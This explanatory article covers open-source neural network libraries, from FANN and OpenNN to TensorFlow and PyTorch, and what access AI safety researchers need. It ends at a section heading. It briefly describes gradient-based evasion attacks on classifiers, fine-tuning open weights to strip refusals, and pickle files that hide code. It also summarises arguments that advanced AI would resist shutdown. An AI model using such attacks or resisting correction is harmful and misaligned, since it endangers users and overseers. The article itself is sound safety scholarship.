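# Open-source neural network libraries and who can work on AI safety

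## What the libraries do, what "open" means and what safety research needs

A neural network library (or framework) is software that supplies the parts for building, training and running neural networks, the technique behind most of today's artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these libraries, including OpenNN, TensorFlow and PyTorch, are open source, meaning their licences let anyone use, study, change and share the code. They are free and save their users a lot of programming. This has made experiments easier for many people, including those who do AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to find and limit the severe harms they could cause. It has also helped people who want to cause harm. How much free code helps either group depends on what else their projects need.

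### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. The first layer takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new set for the next. Layers are made up of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The weights determine what the network does. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image model, where the first layers might pick out edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. These features appear as training adjusts the weights, without a programmer writing them in.

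Training works by measuring an error and reducing it in small steps. Take the smallest possible network, with a single weight w and the output w × x. Suppose that w is 2, the input x is 3 and the right answer is 9. The output is 6, and the squared error is (6 − 9)² = 9. The gradient, which says how the error changes when the weight changes slightly, is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. It is negative, so the error falls as w rises. The rule for the update is:

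new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

With a step size of 0.01, w becomes 2.18, the output 6.54 and the error about 6.05. Repeating this step many times brings w close to 3, where the error is zero. In a larger network, the gradient is a list with one entry for each weight, calculated by working backwards from the error through each layer.

Language models learn in the same way, with billions of weights. During pre-training, developers train a model on vast amounts of text for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once. Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples, then changes the model's behaviour, for instance so that it refuses dangerous requests. The processing power used for training is called compute. According to Bengio and colleagues, developing a frontier model (one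 of the most capable at the time) from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

### What a library supplies

A programmer can write the one-weight example by hand in a minute. For a network of many layers, the programmer has to derive the gradient formulas, code them in the right order and find any sign error that makes the network learn badly without crashing. A modern library removes most of that work. It supplies layers, error functions, arithmetic routines that run on GPUs, and an optimiser, which updates the weights. It also computes the gradients from the user's program (automatic differentiation). The user still has to write a short loop that loads some examples, runs the network, measures the error, computes the gradients and updates the weights.

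Other libraries build on these. *OpenLanguageModel* (2026) presents a library for teaching and research, built on PyTorch. It has seven contributors and includes a beginner's course and a tutorial on training a first small language model. Transformers gives access to models that others have already trained, LitGPT offers compact training recipes, and LMFlow focuses on fine-tuning. A newcomer can therefore start at almost any point in the process, but the libraries don't supply the GPUs.

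### Open code, open weights and access through an API

People use "open" to mean several things. An open-source library provides tools but no trained model. An open-weight model is a trained network whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and training code are public. A fully open model also comes with its data and training code. A closed model stays on machines its developer controls, and outsiders can use it only through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send it requests.

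Bengio and colleagues divide access more finely, into seven levels. The most closed models cannot be used by outsiders at all. The next three levels are models inside a particular app, models behind an API, and models whose API also permits fine-tuning. The last three are downloadable weights, weights with data and code under a licence that restricts their use, and weights, data and code without restrictions.

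Companies and journalists often loosely describe open-weight models as "open source". Meta's Llama models, for example, carry a restrictive licence and come with code for running them but not for training them. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) argues that weights alone do not let people fully study or modify a system, because the original developer's choices about data become everyone else's defaults. The Initiative campaigns for open source and has a stake in who gets to use the label, but the distinction does affect research. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a way to stop models reciting their training text. OLMo-7B has a public training corpus, so the researchers could trace recited passages to the training data, and they tested the method on 634 of them. Llama 2's corpus is unavailable, so they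 used a different collection of text as a stand-in and could not confirm that the model had trained on the passages they suppressed.

Other studies need the training history. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) examines the order in which skills appear, which the finished weights could not show, using roughly twenty copies of each model saved during training (checkpoints). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a release that supports this kind of work by including every stage's checkpoints, the training data, the code and the training logs. Even a very open release can still restrict access. The *Apertus 1.5* (2026) models are available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, with open data and code, but users must accept an acceptable-use policy before they download the final models.

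Downloadable weights give the same control to people with bad intentions. They can fine-tune a model until it stops refusing harmful requests and run it where nobody monitors them. The developer cannot recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues discuss judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools and information already allow.

Auditors, who examine AI systems from outside, have their own terms for levels of access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as being able to choose inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers the weights, the gradients and the activations (the values that neurons produce on a given input). Documents, training data and the developer's own test results count as "outside-the-box"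 access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box auditing to crash-testing a car, and having the weights to being able to inspect every component as well. The boundaries are not settled. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. A developer could also give an outsider deep access without a download, by letting them run any analysis on a model but not copy it.

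### The cost of using an open model

A person may be allowed to download a model but have no machine that can run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates availability from accessibility, using Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion weights, as an example. At the usual precision of two bytes per weight, the weights alone take up 810 gigabytes. One Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre GPU, holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000. Running the model at this precision takes twelve of them, which comes to about $300,000, not including servers. Storing the weights at half the precision lowers the minimum to eight GPUs, or about $200,000. A small model with 8 billion weights can run on a personal computer.

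Renting twelve H100s costs $24 an hour at the price Ettinger and colleagues assume, $2 an hour for each. Fine-tuning is often cheap as well. Uptime Institute's *How AI training choices affect infrastructure costs* (2026) reports that modest systems can often finish it within days or even hours. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* puts the compute for a top model at around $10,000 for fine-tuning and $10 million for training from scratch. Olmo 3's flagship model, which has 32 billion weights, cost less to train. It used 1,024 H100s for about 56 days, which works out at $2.75 million. That figure covers applying a finished recipe but not any research into changing it.

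### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Free libraries and open models often appear under the banner of "democratising AI". Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found that AI companies use the phrase for four different aims:

- **Use:** more people can use AI products, for instance through a chat website.
- **Development:** more people can help to design, build and examine AI systems.
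- **Profits:** the money that AI earns reaches more people, through taxes or donations, say.
- **Governance:** more people have a say in decisions about AI, including decisions about who may use it.

These aims can conflict. If the public wants limits on access to a dangerous model, democratic governance makes development less democratic. Seger and colleagues conclude that the value of wider access depends on the interests of the people it affects, rather than wider access being good in itself.

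The history of neural network libraries is mainly about development, which includes safety research because outsiders who study a model may find flaws that its makers missed. Sharing models is only one way to widen participation in development. Seger and colleagues also list access to compute, project coordination, education, and tools for people with little programming experience. One of their examples is BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 volunteers built over a year with French government funding and coordination by the company Hugging Face. No library provides that funding or coordination.

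### What each kind of safety research needs

Some safety research is theoretical, such as work on when a system would have reason to resist shutdown, and needs no model. In evaluations, researchers give a model questions or tasks and score its replies. In fine-tuning experiments, they alter a model's behaviour, for example to see whether it has a hidden dangerous ability. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained network and how that produces its behaviour. They might set one part of the network to zero and see which skill disappears, or copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Researchers train models from scratch when they want to study training itself, such as what happens if developers leave certain texts out of the data.

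| Kind of research | Code | Weights | Compute | Rough computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | None, or small simulations | None | A laptop at most | Close to nothing |
| Prompting and evaluation | Scripts to send prompts and score replies | Not needed; an API will do | The developer's, through the API | Tens to thousands of dollars |
| Fine-tuning experiments | A training library | Open weights, or an API that permits fine-tuning | One GPU for small models, many for large ones | About $50 for a day on one H100; $10,000 or more for large models |
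| Interpretability | A library that exposes internal values | Open weights or equivalent white-box access | A personal computer for small models; 8 to 12 H100s for a 405-billion-weight model | Close to nothing, up to about $24 an hour |
| Training from scratch | A full training and data pipeline | None at the start | A laptop for a toy network; 1,024 H100s for Olmo 3 | Close to nothing, up to $2.75 million for Olmo 3 and far more at the frontier |

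The costs are estimates from the prices above and exclude salaries, which make up nearly all the cost of theory work. An evaluation with 10,000 questions, and 500 tokens (pieces of words) in each question and each reply, costs $200 at the GPT-4 prices that Solaiman and colleagues recorded in early 2025. Those prices were $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer cost more to evaluate.

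Published research fits this pattern fairly well. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) classified 66 safety papers by the access they used. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone, while 5 of the 15 evaluation papers did. Nearly three quarters of the papers on making models more honest or helpful involved fine-tuning. Company researchers mostly studied their own organisations' models (26 of 37 papers), and academics mostly studied models they could download (10 of 18). The sample ends in April 2023 and leans towards industry because the search began with the publications of five AI companies and research groups.

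The table does not show whether a cheap model is good enough for a given study. Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers, and seven of them, all academics, said that lack of access to suitable models often decided whether a project went ahead. Some behaviours appeared only in the largest models. One interviewee wondered whether it was worth studying the mechanism behind a skill in a downloadable model that barely had the skill. That concern is somewhat weaker now, because Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders often get only black-box access to closed models, at the developer's discretion. A forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, calls the difference between what company staff and outside safety researchers can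 use the "model access gap".

Five barriers can keep a would-be safety researcher out: code, skill, compute, access to trained models, and funding and mentoring. Free libraries directly address only the first. Libraries and courses also make programming easier to learn, but researchers still need to know which experiments are worth running. Some researchers can't afford the compute for large-scale experiments, and the resulting difference in research capacity is called the compute divide. Researchers can study a trained model only if its developer releases the weights or grants some other access. Lack of funding and mentoring most affects independent researchers, who have no post at a company, university or research institute. They often work on a grant or in their spare time, without a senior colleague to point out flaws in their experiments.

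## Gradients by hand and the first free libraries, to 2014

In the 1980s and 1990s, many people who wanted to train a neural network worked out the gradient formulas on paper and wrote their own code. Free libraries gradually made this unnecessary, but for a long time only for a few standard designs, so anyone with an idea for a new kind of network still had to work out the gradients by hand.

### One training step by hand

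The earlier example had one weight and needed one gradient formula. A network with a hidden neuron between the input and the output needs two. Suppose the input x is 2, the weight into the hidden neuron (w₁) is 0.5, the weight from the hidden neuron to the output (w₂) is 3, and the right answer is 1. The hidden neuron applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The error is half the squared difference between the output and the right answer.

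Running the network forwards gives:

- hidden value = ReLU(0.5 × 2) = 1
- output = 3 × 1 = 3
- error = ½ × (3 − 1)² = 2

The programmer then works backwards from the error, multiplying by one slope at a time. This is the chain rule of calculus, and its use in neural networks is called back-propagation.

- The slope of the error with respect to the output is 3 − 1 = 2.
- The output is w₂ times the hidden value, so the gradient for w₂ is 2 × 1 = 2.
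- The slope of the error with respect to the hidden value is 2 × w₂ = 6.
- ReLU has a slope of 1 when its input is positive. Its input here is w₁ × 2, so the gradient for w₁ is 6 × 1 × 2 = 12.

With a step size of 0.01, w₁ falls from 0.5 to 0.38 and w₂ from 3 to 2.98. The new output is 2.98 × 0.76, or about 2.26, and the error drops from 2 to about 0.80.

Mistakes in this kind of code can be hard to notice. A programmer who forgets to multiply by w₂ on the way back gets 4 for the gradient of w₁ instead of 12. The error still falls, to about 1.52, so the network seems to be learning, only more slowly. The programmer can catch the mistake by changing the weight slightly and running the network again. Raising w₁ from 0.5 to 0.501 raises the error from 2 to about 2.012, and dividing that change by 0.001 gives roughly 12. This method, called numerical differentiation, needs no formulas, but it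 takes at least one extra run for every weight, which makes it far too slow for training a large network.

### Why a new design meant new code

Some changes to a network need only a small correction to the gradient calculation. If the error is the difference between output and answer, ignoring the sign, its slope is 1 instead of 2 and the two gradients become 6 and 1. If the hidden neuron applies the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function popular at the time, the programmer has to replace ReLU's slope with the formula for the new function's slope, which gives about 0.42 here.

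Changes to the architecture take more work. Convolutional layers, which suit images, apply the same weights at many positions, so the programmer has to add up the gradients from all of them. Recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time, so the backward calculation has to go through the items in reverse. Researchers had to derive, code and check the gradients for each of these designs before they could test whether it worked well.

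### SNNS and FANN

A team at the University of Stuttgart wrote one of the early shared tools, the Stuttgart Neural Network Simulator (SNNS), in C for Unix workstations. It included a range of standard networks and training methods, so people who used those designs didn't have to derive gradients. Users could add other activation functions and learning procedures, but had to write them themselves. SNNS came under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL) only in July 2008. That licence lets closed commercial programs use a library, as long as people who receive the library can get its source code, including any changes.

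The Fast Artificial Neural Network library (FANN) was under the LGPL from the start. Nissen (2003), in *Implementation of a Fast Artificial Neural Network Library (FANN)*, describes a C library for multilayer feedforward networks, in which numbers pass only from the input towards the output. It could run on cheap processors that handle only whole numbers. Steffen Nissen wrote it as a graduate project at the University of Copenhagen, and one of his aims was a computer-controlled player for the video game *Quake III Arena* that would learn from playing (*Preface*). He also hoped people would read the report as a first lesson in programming with a neural network library (*Introduction*).

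FANN made the standard case very easy. Its developers say a user can create, train and run a network with three function calls, and can do so from more than 15 programming languages. They also claim it is up to 150 times as fast as other libraries. The three calls were enough for someone who wanted predictions from a table of data, but a researcher who wanted a layer that FANN didn't have still had to write C.

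### Flood, later OpenNN

OpenNN, first called Flood, began at the International Center for Numerical Methods in Engineering (CIMNE) in Barcelona. Histories of the library usually trace it to RAMFLOOD, an EU-funded project on flood emergencies. OpenNN's developers say that development began in 2002, while other accounts give 2003. The difference may arise because RAMFLOOD's own start date varies between sources. CIMNE's project record, *Decision support system for risk assessment and management of floods*, lists a start in October 2002 and a European Commission grant of €425,000. The final report, *Decision Support System for Risk Assessment and Management of Floods* (Oñate, Piazzese and colleagues, 2005), dates the work from January 2003 to March 2005.

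The RAMFLOOD partners already had a program that simulated how water spreads over a flood plain, but it was too slow for emergency services, which needed results within seconds. Oñate and colleagues therefore ran the simulator on many random floods and trained neural networks to imitate it. They described each flood with three numbers: the time of the peak, the flow at the peak and the total duration. The networks predicted the water's maximum speed, its maximum depth, the product of speed and depth, and how long the ground would stay wet. Each quantity had a separate network at every point of the map.

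These networks were tiny, each with three inputs, 15 hidden neurons and one output. That makes 76 adjustable numbers, including the constant that each neuron adds to its sum. The team's procedure for choosing the size started with about 10 hidden neurons and about 100 simulated floods. If a network could not fit its training data closely enough, they added about two neurons. If it fitted the training data but did badly on floods it had not seen, they simulated about 50 more. From earlier work on floods, they expected to need at least 250 simulations. The approach seems to have been useful, since CORDIS's *Powerful decision support to minimise the impact of floods* reports that the trial sites in Spain and Greece kept using the system after the project ended. CORDIS is the EU's service for publicising EU-funded research, so the article is unlikely to focus on failures.

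#### How Flood divided up the work

Flood's C++ code had three main parts:

- The **multilayer perceptron** was the network itself, made of layers in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the layer before.
- The **objective functional** gave the network a score to minimise, such as the squared error.
- The **training algorithm** changed the weights to improve that score.

A user could replace one part and keep the other two. CIMNE's *Flood::TrainingAlgorithm Class Reference* lists six training algorithms, from gradient descent to random search, and most users never had to work out a gradient by hand.

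Gradients still had to be written by hand, but the library's author did this instead of its users. CIMNE's *Flood::SumSquaredError Class Reference*, generated in July 2010, lists separate functions for the output errors, the hidden-neuron errors, the output-layer gradient and the hidden-layer gradient. These match the backward steps of the worked example fairly closely. The source file for this error function is more than 1,200 lines long, and the mean squared error, which differs only by a division, has its own file.

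The worked example would not have run in Flood. CIMNE's *Flood::MultilayerPerceptron Class Reference* lists five activation functions, and ReLU is not among them. A user would have had to edit the library's source to add ReLU and its derivatives.

New objectives were easier to add. A user had to write code for the score, but CIMNE's *Flood::ObjectiveFunctional Class Reference* indicates that Flood could estimate the derivatives by numerical differentiation. Each gradient would require 76 extra evaluations for a network the size of RAMFLOOD's, which an ordinary computer could manage, but a million for a network with a million weights.

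#### What people used it for

The name "objective functional" comes from a branch of mathematics that looks for the best function or curve for some purpose, and Flood's author, Roberto López, built the library around it. *Flood. An open source neural networks C++ library* (López, 2010), a free 256-page book, has chapters on fitting data and recognising patterns, but also on optimal control, optimal shape design and inverse problems. In a shape-design problem, the network's output might describe the outline of an object and the score might be the drag on it. The network then learns from a physical model, without a table of examples. Other researchers applied the library to solar power plants and chemical analysis.

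Using the library took some skill in C++. One reviewer on the software-hosting site SourceForge liked the design but could not tell which part of a program should delete objects from memory, and spent a long time reading the source to fix the resulting crashes. Another found no usable documentation. Other reviewers were happy with the library, and a handful of reviews is weak evidence, but the complaints show that a free library could still be too hard for a beginner to use.

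#### OpenNN's limits, then and now

By May 2014 the library had its present name, and Lopez (2014) still described it in *Open NN* as an implementation of the multilayer perceptron. The library now belongs in practice to Artelnics, a company incorporated in Salamanca that same year. Artelnics maintains the code and sells Neural Designer, a program based on OpenNN for people who don't want to write code.

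Version 8.0.0 of OpenNN added text classification, convolutional networks for images and a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. According to OpenNN's *Open-source neural networks in C++*, the library now comes with pretrained language models, including GPT-2 Small and a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, and can run on Nvidia GPUs. The project's description in SourceForge's *OpenNN* is out of date, since it says the library does not deal with computer vision or natural language processing. The uses it suggests include predicting which customers will leave, diagnosing illness early and planning machine maintenance.

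OpenNN versions up to 8.x remain under the LGPL, but version 26.0 is available under either a commercial licence from Artelnics or version 3 of the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL). The AGPL is still an open-source licence, but it is stricter than the LGPL. A company that modifies the library and runs it as an online service has to offer its users the source code. A business that wants to keep its own program closed now has a reason to buy the commercial licence.

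### The 2007 case for open machine learning software

Despite these libraries, much of the newest work in machine learning reached other researchers only as papers. Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues (2007), in *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning*, argued that the field made poor use of its many powerful algorithms because researchers did not openly share their implementations. Existing software was hard to use, and programs from different groups worked badly together. The paper's 16 authors included Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks.

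They saw the problem as one of incentives. Academics earn credit for papers, and turning a rough experiment into software that strangers can use takes months that could go into another paper. Sonnenburg and colleagues proposed a collection of peer-reviewed software in which each program would come with a short article. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* set up such a track the same year. One of the people who helped plan it explained the thinking in a blog post, Earning My Turns' *Open Source ML Software Track in JMLR* (2007). He had argued at a workshop the year before that resources follow recognition and citations, so software needed a way to earn both.

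The new track's effect is unclear. Open-source machine learning software flourished in the following years, but the papers that introduced Theano, Torch7 and Caffe, three of the most influential libraries, all appeared elsewhere. The libraries' developers may have had other reasons to share their code, such as wanting colleagues to build on it.

### Torch, Theano and Caffe

Torch began in 2002 as a C++ library from IDIAP, a Swiss research institute. Its 2011 version, Torch7, let users write their programs in Lua, a simple scripting language, and run the heavy arithmetic on GPUs. Each layer was a module that computed an output and passed gradients back. Users could stack modules in new arrangements and the library would link up the gradient calculations, but anyone who invented a new module still had to write its gradient calculation by hand.

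Theano, which researchers at the University of Montreal presented in 2010, removed that step as well. It was an early and widely used example of automatic differentiation in a neural network library. The user wrote the network and its error as formulas in Python, and Theano worked out the formulas for the gradients and turned all the formulas into fast code for an ordinary processor or a GPU. For the worked example, the user would write the lines for the hidden value, the output and the error, then ask for the gradients with respect to w₁ and w₂, and Theano would return 12 and 2. The user could switch to a different error function by changing one line. However, Theano had to compile the whole calculation before running it, which took time, and its error messages often made it hard to tell which line was at fault.

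Speed mattered more after 2012, when a convolutional network trained on two GPUs won a prominent image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Yangqing Jia released Caffe, a library built for networks like that one, in December 2013 while he was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. Users could define a standard network without programming by listing its layers in a text file, but a new type of layer still required C++ and a handwritten gradient. Users also shared trained weights in a collection called the Model Zoo, an early form of open-weight release. A student could download an image network that had taken days to train and adapt it to a new task in a few hours, which saved compute as well as programming.

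By the end of 2014, a researcher could get gradients automatically, compute them on GPUs and start from a trained model, but could rarely do all three in one convenient library. Google released TensorFlow in November 2015.

### AI safety work before 2015

Very little of this reached AI safety, then a small field that mostly produced arguments and mathematics. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that advanced systems with many different goals would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves from being switched off. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought such arguments to a wide audience. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded in 2000, under another name, to speed up the development of AI. It turned to the risks some years later, and by 2014 its research concentrated on decision theory and logic. In *Corrigibility* (2014), a study that needed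 only pen and paper, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues looked for a goal that would make an AI system accept being shut down without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the shutdown. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

A free library was little help to people who worked this way. They asked about machines that could plan, understand their own situation and foresee what their operators would do. A network that predicts flood depths from three numbers does none of this, so training one would not have taught Omohundro or Bostrom much. To join them, a newcomer needed mathematics or philosophy, time to write and, to work full time, one of very few paid posts. Many contributors came in through blogs and online forums, which did not require programming.

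One well-documented exception is *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, who called their work computer security. It showed how to disguise a malicious PDF file so that a trained classifier would pass it as harmless. The attack used gradients in a new way, to change the input while keeping the weights fixed. In the worked example, the slope of the output with respect to x is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so lowering x by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.15. An attacker who repeats such steps can lower a file's score below the level that triggers an alarm. The group derived the necessary gradients by hand, including those for a network with one hidden layer. Its testing tool, AdversariaLib, relied on FANN.

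In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes too small for a person to see could make large image networks misclassify a picture. Attacks of both kinds later became a standard subject in AI safety. They also suggest that weak models only partly explain why the field ran so few experiments before 2015, because researchers could expose a real flaw using a network small enough for FANN. But the university and company researchers who found these flaws could derive gradients for themselves. FANN probably saved Biggio's group some programming, but they probably would not have given up without it.

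## TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch, 2015 to 2018

Like Theano, TensorFlow computed gradients automatically and ran on GPUs, but Google's engineers maintained it and soon added trained image models. Keras let beginners describe a standard network in a few lines, and Facebook's PyTorch let researchers write unusual networks as ordinary Python programs. By the end of 2018, someone with a web browser who knew a little Python could train a small network on a remote GPU for free. It is much harder to establish how many people did so and who they were.

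### Why Google released TensorFlow

Google built its earlier system, DistBelief, in 2011, and it could spread training over thousands of processor cores. Dean and Monga (2015) announced its successor in *TensorFlow* and explained that DistBelief was hard to configure and handled little besides neural networks. It also depended so heavily on Google's internal infrastructure that the company's researchers could hardly share their code with outsiders. TensorFlow ran on ordinary computers, and its Apache 2.0 licence let people at any institution use it and build closed products on it.

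A second announcement, Google's *TensorFlow*, described the intended users as "everyone from academic researchers, to engineers, to hobbyists". Google wanted them to exchange ideas through working code as well as papers, similar to what Sonnenburg and colleagues had asked for in 2007. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024) quotes Google's Jeff Dean, who also hoped that outsiders would adopt TensorFlow and help improve it.

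In *Celebrating TensorFlow's First Year*, TensorFlow's product manager, Stone (2016), reported that more than 480 people had contributed to the library, making over 10,000 changes to its code, and that the code-sharing site GitHub listed more than 3,000 related projects. The contributors included Google employees, outside researchers, independent programmers, students and developers at other large companies, but Stone did not say how many belonged to each group. Contributing to a library also takes far more skill than using it, so the figures are a poor guide to the number of beginners. Stone's examples of users are better evidence of use by beginners. A Japanese farmer had trained a model to sort cucumbers by size and shape, and marine biologists were using TensorFlow to find sea cows in tens of thousands of photographs. Companies naturally pick their best stories for an anniversary, but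 the farmer at least was the kind of user that earlier libraries rarely reached.

### From a program to its gradients

Modern frameworks treat a program as a graph of simple operations, such as multiplying two numbers or applying ReLU. The graph's connections show which results each operation uses. For each operation, the framework's developers have written one function that computes the result and another that converts the slope of the error with respect to that result into slopes for the operation's inputs. For multiplication, the second function finds each factor's slope by multiplying the incoming slope by the other factor. For ReLU, it passes the slope on if the input was positive and replaces it with zero otherwise.

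The small network worked out by hand earlier had an input x of 2, weights w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3, and a right answer of 1. In PyTorch, once the user has set these numbers and marked the two weights as adjustable, the whole training calculation is:

```python
a = w1 * x
h = torch.relu(a)
y = w2 * h
error = 0.5 * (y - 1)**2
error.backward()
```

The first four lines are the forward pass. PyTorch computes each value, stores the ones it will need later and adds each operation to the graph. The last line starts the backward pass. PyTorch begins at the error, whose slope with respect to itself is 1, and goes through the graph in reverse, running the second piece of code for each operation. At the end it has a gradient for each weight. This method is reverse-mode automatic differentiation, and the back-propagation of the 1980s is a special case of it.

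To try the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) instead of ReLU, the researcher changes the second line to `h = torch.tanh(a)` and reruns the program. The table gives each quantity's value in the forward pass and the slope of the error with respect to that quantity in the backward pass.

| Quantity | Value with ReLU | Slope with ReLU | Value with tanh | Slope with tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| error | 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
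| y (output) | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 1.28 |
| w₂ | 3 | **2** | 3 | **0.98** |
| h (hidden value) | 1 | 6 | 0.76 | 3.85 |
| a | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1.62 |
| w₁ | 0.5 | **12** | 0.5 | **3.24** |

The ReLU gradients, 2 and 12, match the ones found by hand. The tanh version required no new derivation, because the library's developers had already written the backward rule for tanh.

The architecture is just as easy to change. Adding the line `h = torch.relu(w1 * h)` after the original second line makes the network use w₁ twice, just as a simple recurrent network reuses its weights. The output becomes 1.5, and the gradient for w₁ becomes 3 because PyTorch automatically adds the contributions of 1.5 from each use.

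The method uses more memory than running the network. The framework needs the hidden value h to compute the gradient for w₂, so it has to keep h in memory until the backward pass reaches that point. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) calls this record of earlier results a "tape", and *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) notes that in the worst case the tape grows in proportion to the number of operations. This is one reason a GPU that can run a large network may not be able to train it.

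### The cost of a million gradients

Numerical differentiation, the older method of nudging each weight in turn, would need a million extra forward passes to get one gradient for a network with a million weights. Reverse mode needs only a small multiple of the computation in one forward pass, however many weights the network has. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* puts that multiple at typically two to three, and always under six. *Automatic Differentiation in ROOT* (2020), about a data-analysis package for physicists, gives an upper limit of four, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a usual figure of four to five.

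If one forward pass takes a thousandth of a second, nudging a million weights one at a time takes nearly 17 minutes per training step. Reverse mode takes three times as long as a forward pass, or three thousandths of a second. Over 10,000 steps, nudging the weights takes about 116 days, while reverse mode takes 30 seconds.

Frameworks can also differentiate in forward mode, which follows the effect of one weight through the calculation. This avoids the small rounding errors of nudging but still needs a pass for each weight. According to *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), forward mode is therefore as inefficient as nudging for neural networks, and researchers generally don't train them that way. A notable exception is recurrent networks that learn from a continuous stream of data.

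### Fixed graphs and graphs built on the fly

Theano, Caffe and the first versions of TensorFlow used fixed graphs, which meant the user described the whole calculation before the framework ran it. *TorchProbe* (2023), a study of compilers for PyTorch, explains that having the complete graph in advance lets a framework speed up the calculation. The framework can compute constant parts once, avoid repeating the same sub-calculation and merge several operations into one.

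The drawback was that the program no longer behaved like ordinary Python. In early TensorFlow, a user who printed h right after defining it got a description of a node in the graph, because nothing had run yet. As in Theano, mistakes were hard to trace to a particular line. Inputs of different sizes were also awkward to handle. *Landscape of High-performance Python to Develop Data Science and Machine Learning Applications* (2023) mentions TensorFlow Fold, an add-on that offered limited help with this but is no longer maintained.

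PyTorch, which Facebook announced in January 2017 after some early versions in 2016, builds the computation graph as the program runs, so printing a variable shows its value. A loop over the words of a sentence adds one step to the graph for each word, and the user can write ordinary "if" statements that change the network from one example to the next. Researchers could therefore try networks whose shape followed the grammar of each sentence without first working out how to express every possible shape in one graph.

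PyTorch's developers credited Chainer, DyNet and the older Torch with the idea of running operations immediately in *PyTorch* (2019), but argued that Chainer was slow and that the other two relied on less expressive programming languages. They claimed that PyTorch combined immediate execution with nearly the speed of the fastest libraries. Researchers evidently liked the combination, since 296 papers submitted to ICLR 2019, a leading machine learning conference, mentioned PyTorch. *Machine Learning in Python* (2020), a survey of machine learning software, reports that PyTorch was the most-used deep learning library at all the major deep learning conferences that year. TensorFlow 2, released in 2019, made immediate execution the default.

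TensorFlow still looked dominant by other measures. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) ranked libraries by the "stars" that GitHub users had given them, and in 2020 TensorFlow came first and Keras second. Both rankings can be right, because conference papers show what researchers were using at the time, while stars build up over years, since people seldom take them back, and come from engineers and hobbyists as well as researchers.

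### Ready-made GPU code, Keras and trained models

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons involves a million multiplications, none of which depends on another. A GPU can do thousands of them at once, but only with a program that divides up the work and moves the data efficiently. Few researchers could write such programs well. Nvidia's engineers wrote fast routines for the common neural network operations, and the frameworks called these routines automatically. A PyTorch user could move a network to the GPU with one short command and leave the rest of the program almost unchanged.

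Keras made the programs themselves shorter. François Chollet, who later worked on it at Google, released it in March 2015 as a simpler layer on top of Theano, and then adapted it to run on TensorFlow as well. A network the size of RAMFLOOD's takes three statements in Keras:

```python
model = Sequential([Dense(15, activation="tanh", input_shape=(3,)), Dense(1)])
model.compile(optimizer="sgd", loss="mse")
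model.fit(floods, depths, epochs=100)
```

The first statement lists the layers, the second sets the training method and the error function (here the mean squared error), and the third trains the network with 100 passes through the data. FANN's standard networks had been about as easy to set up, but a Keras user could also add a convolutional or recurrent layer by naming it in the list. People who wanted to change the training process still had to learn the details that the short syntax hid.

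TensorFlow users could also start from trained models, as Caffe users already did. Google released several image classifiers during the library's first year, and a user could adapt one by replacing only its last layer. A typical image network of the time had about 25 million weights and passed 2,048 numbers to its last layer. To sort pictures into five new categories, a student could keep the other layers fixed and train a new last layer with 5 × 2,048 + 5 = 10,245 adjustable numbers. A laptop and a few hundred pictures were enough if the pictures were reasonably similar to the original training data.

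Downloading models from strangers was risky, and most beginners probably didn't know it. PyTorch users usually saved weights with pickle, a Python file format that can run hidden code when someone opens the file, so an attacker could offer a useful model that also took over the user's computer. Hugging Face later developed Safetensors, a format that prevents this.

### Free notebooks and free courses

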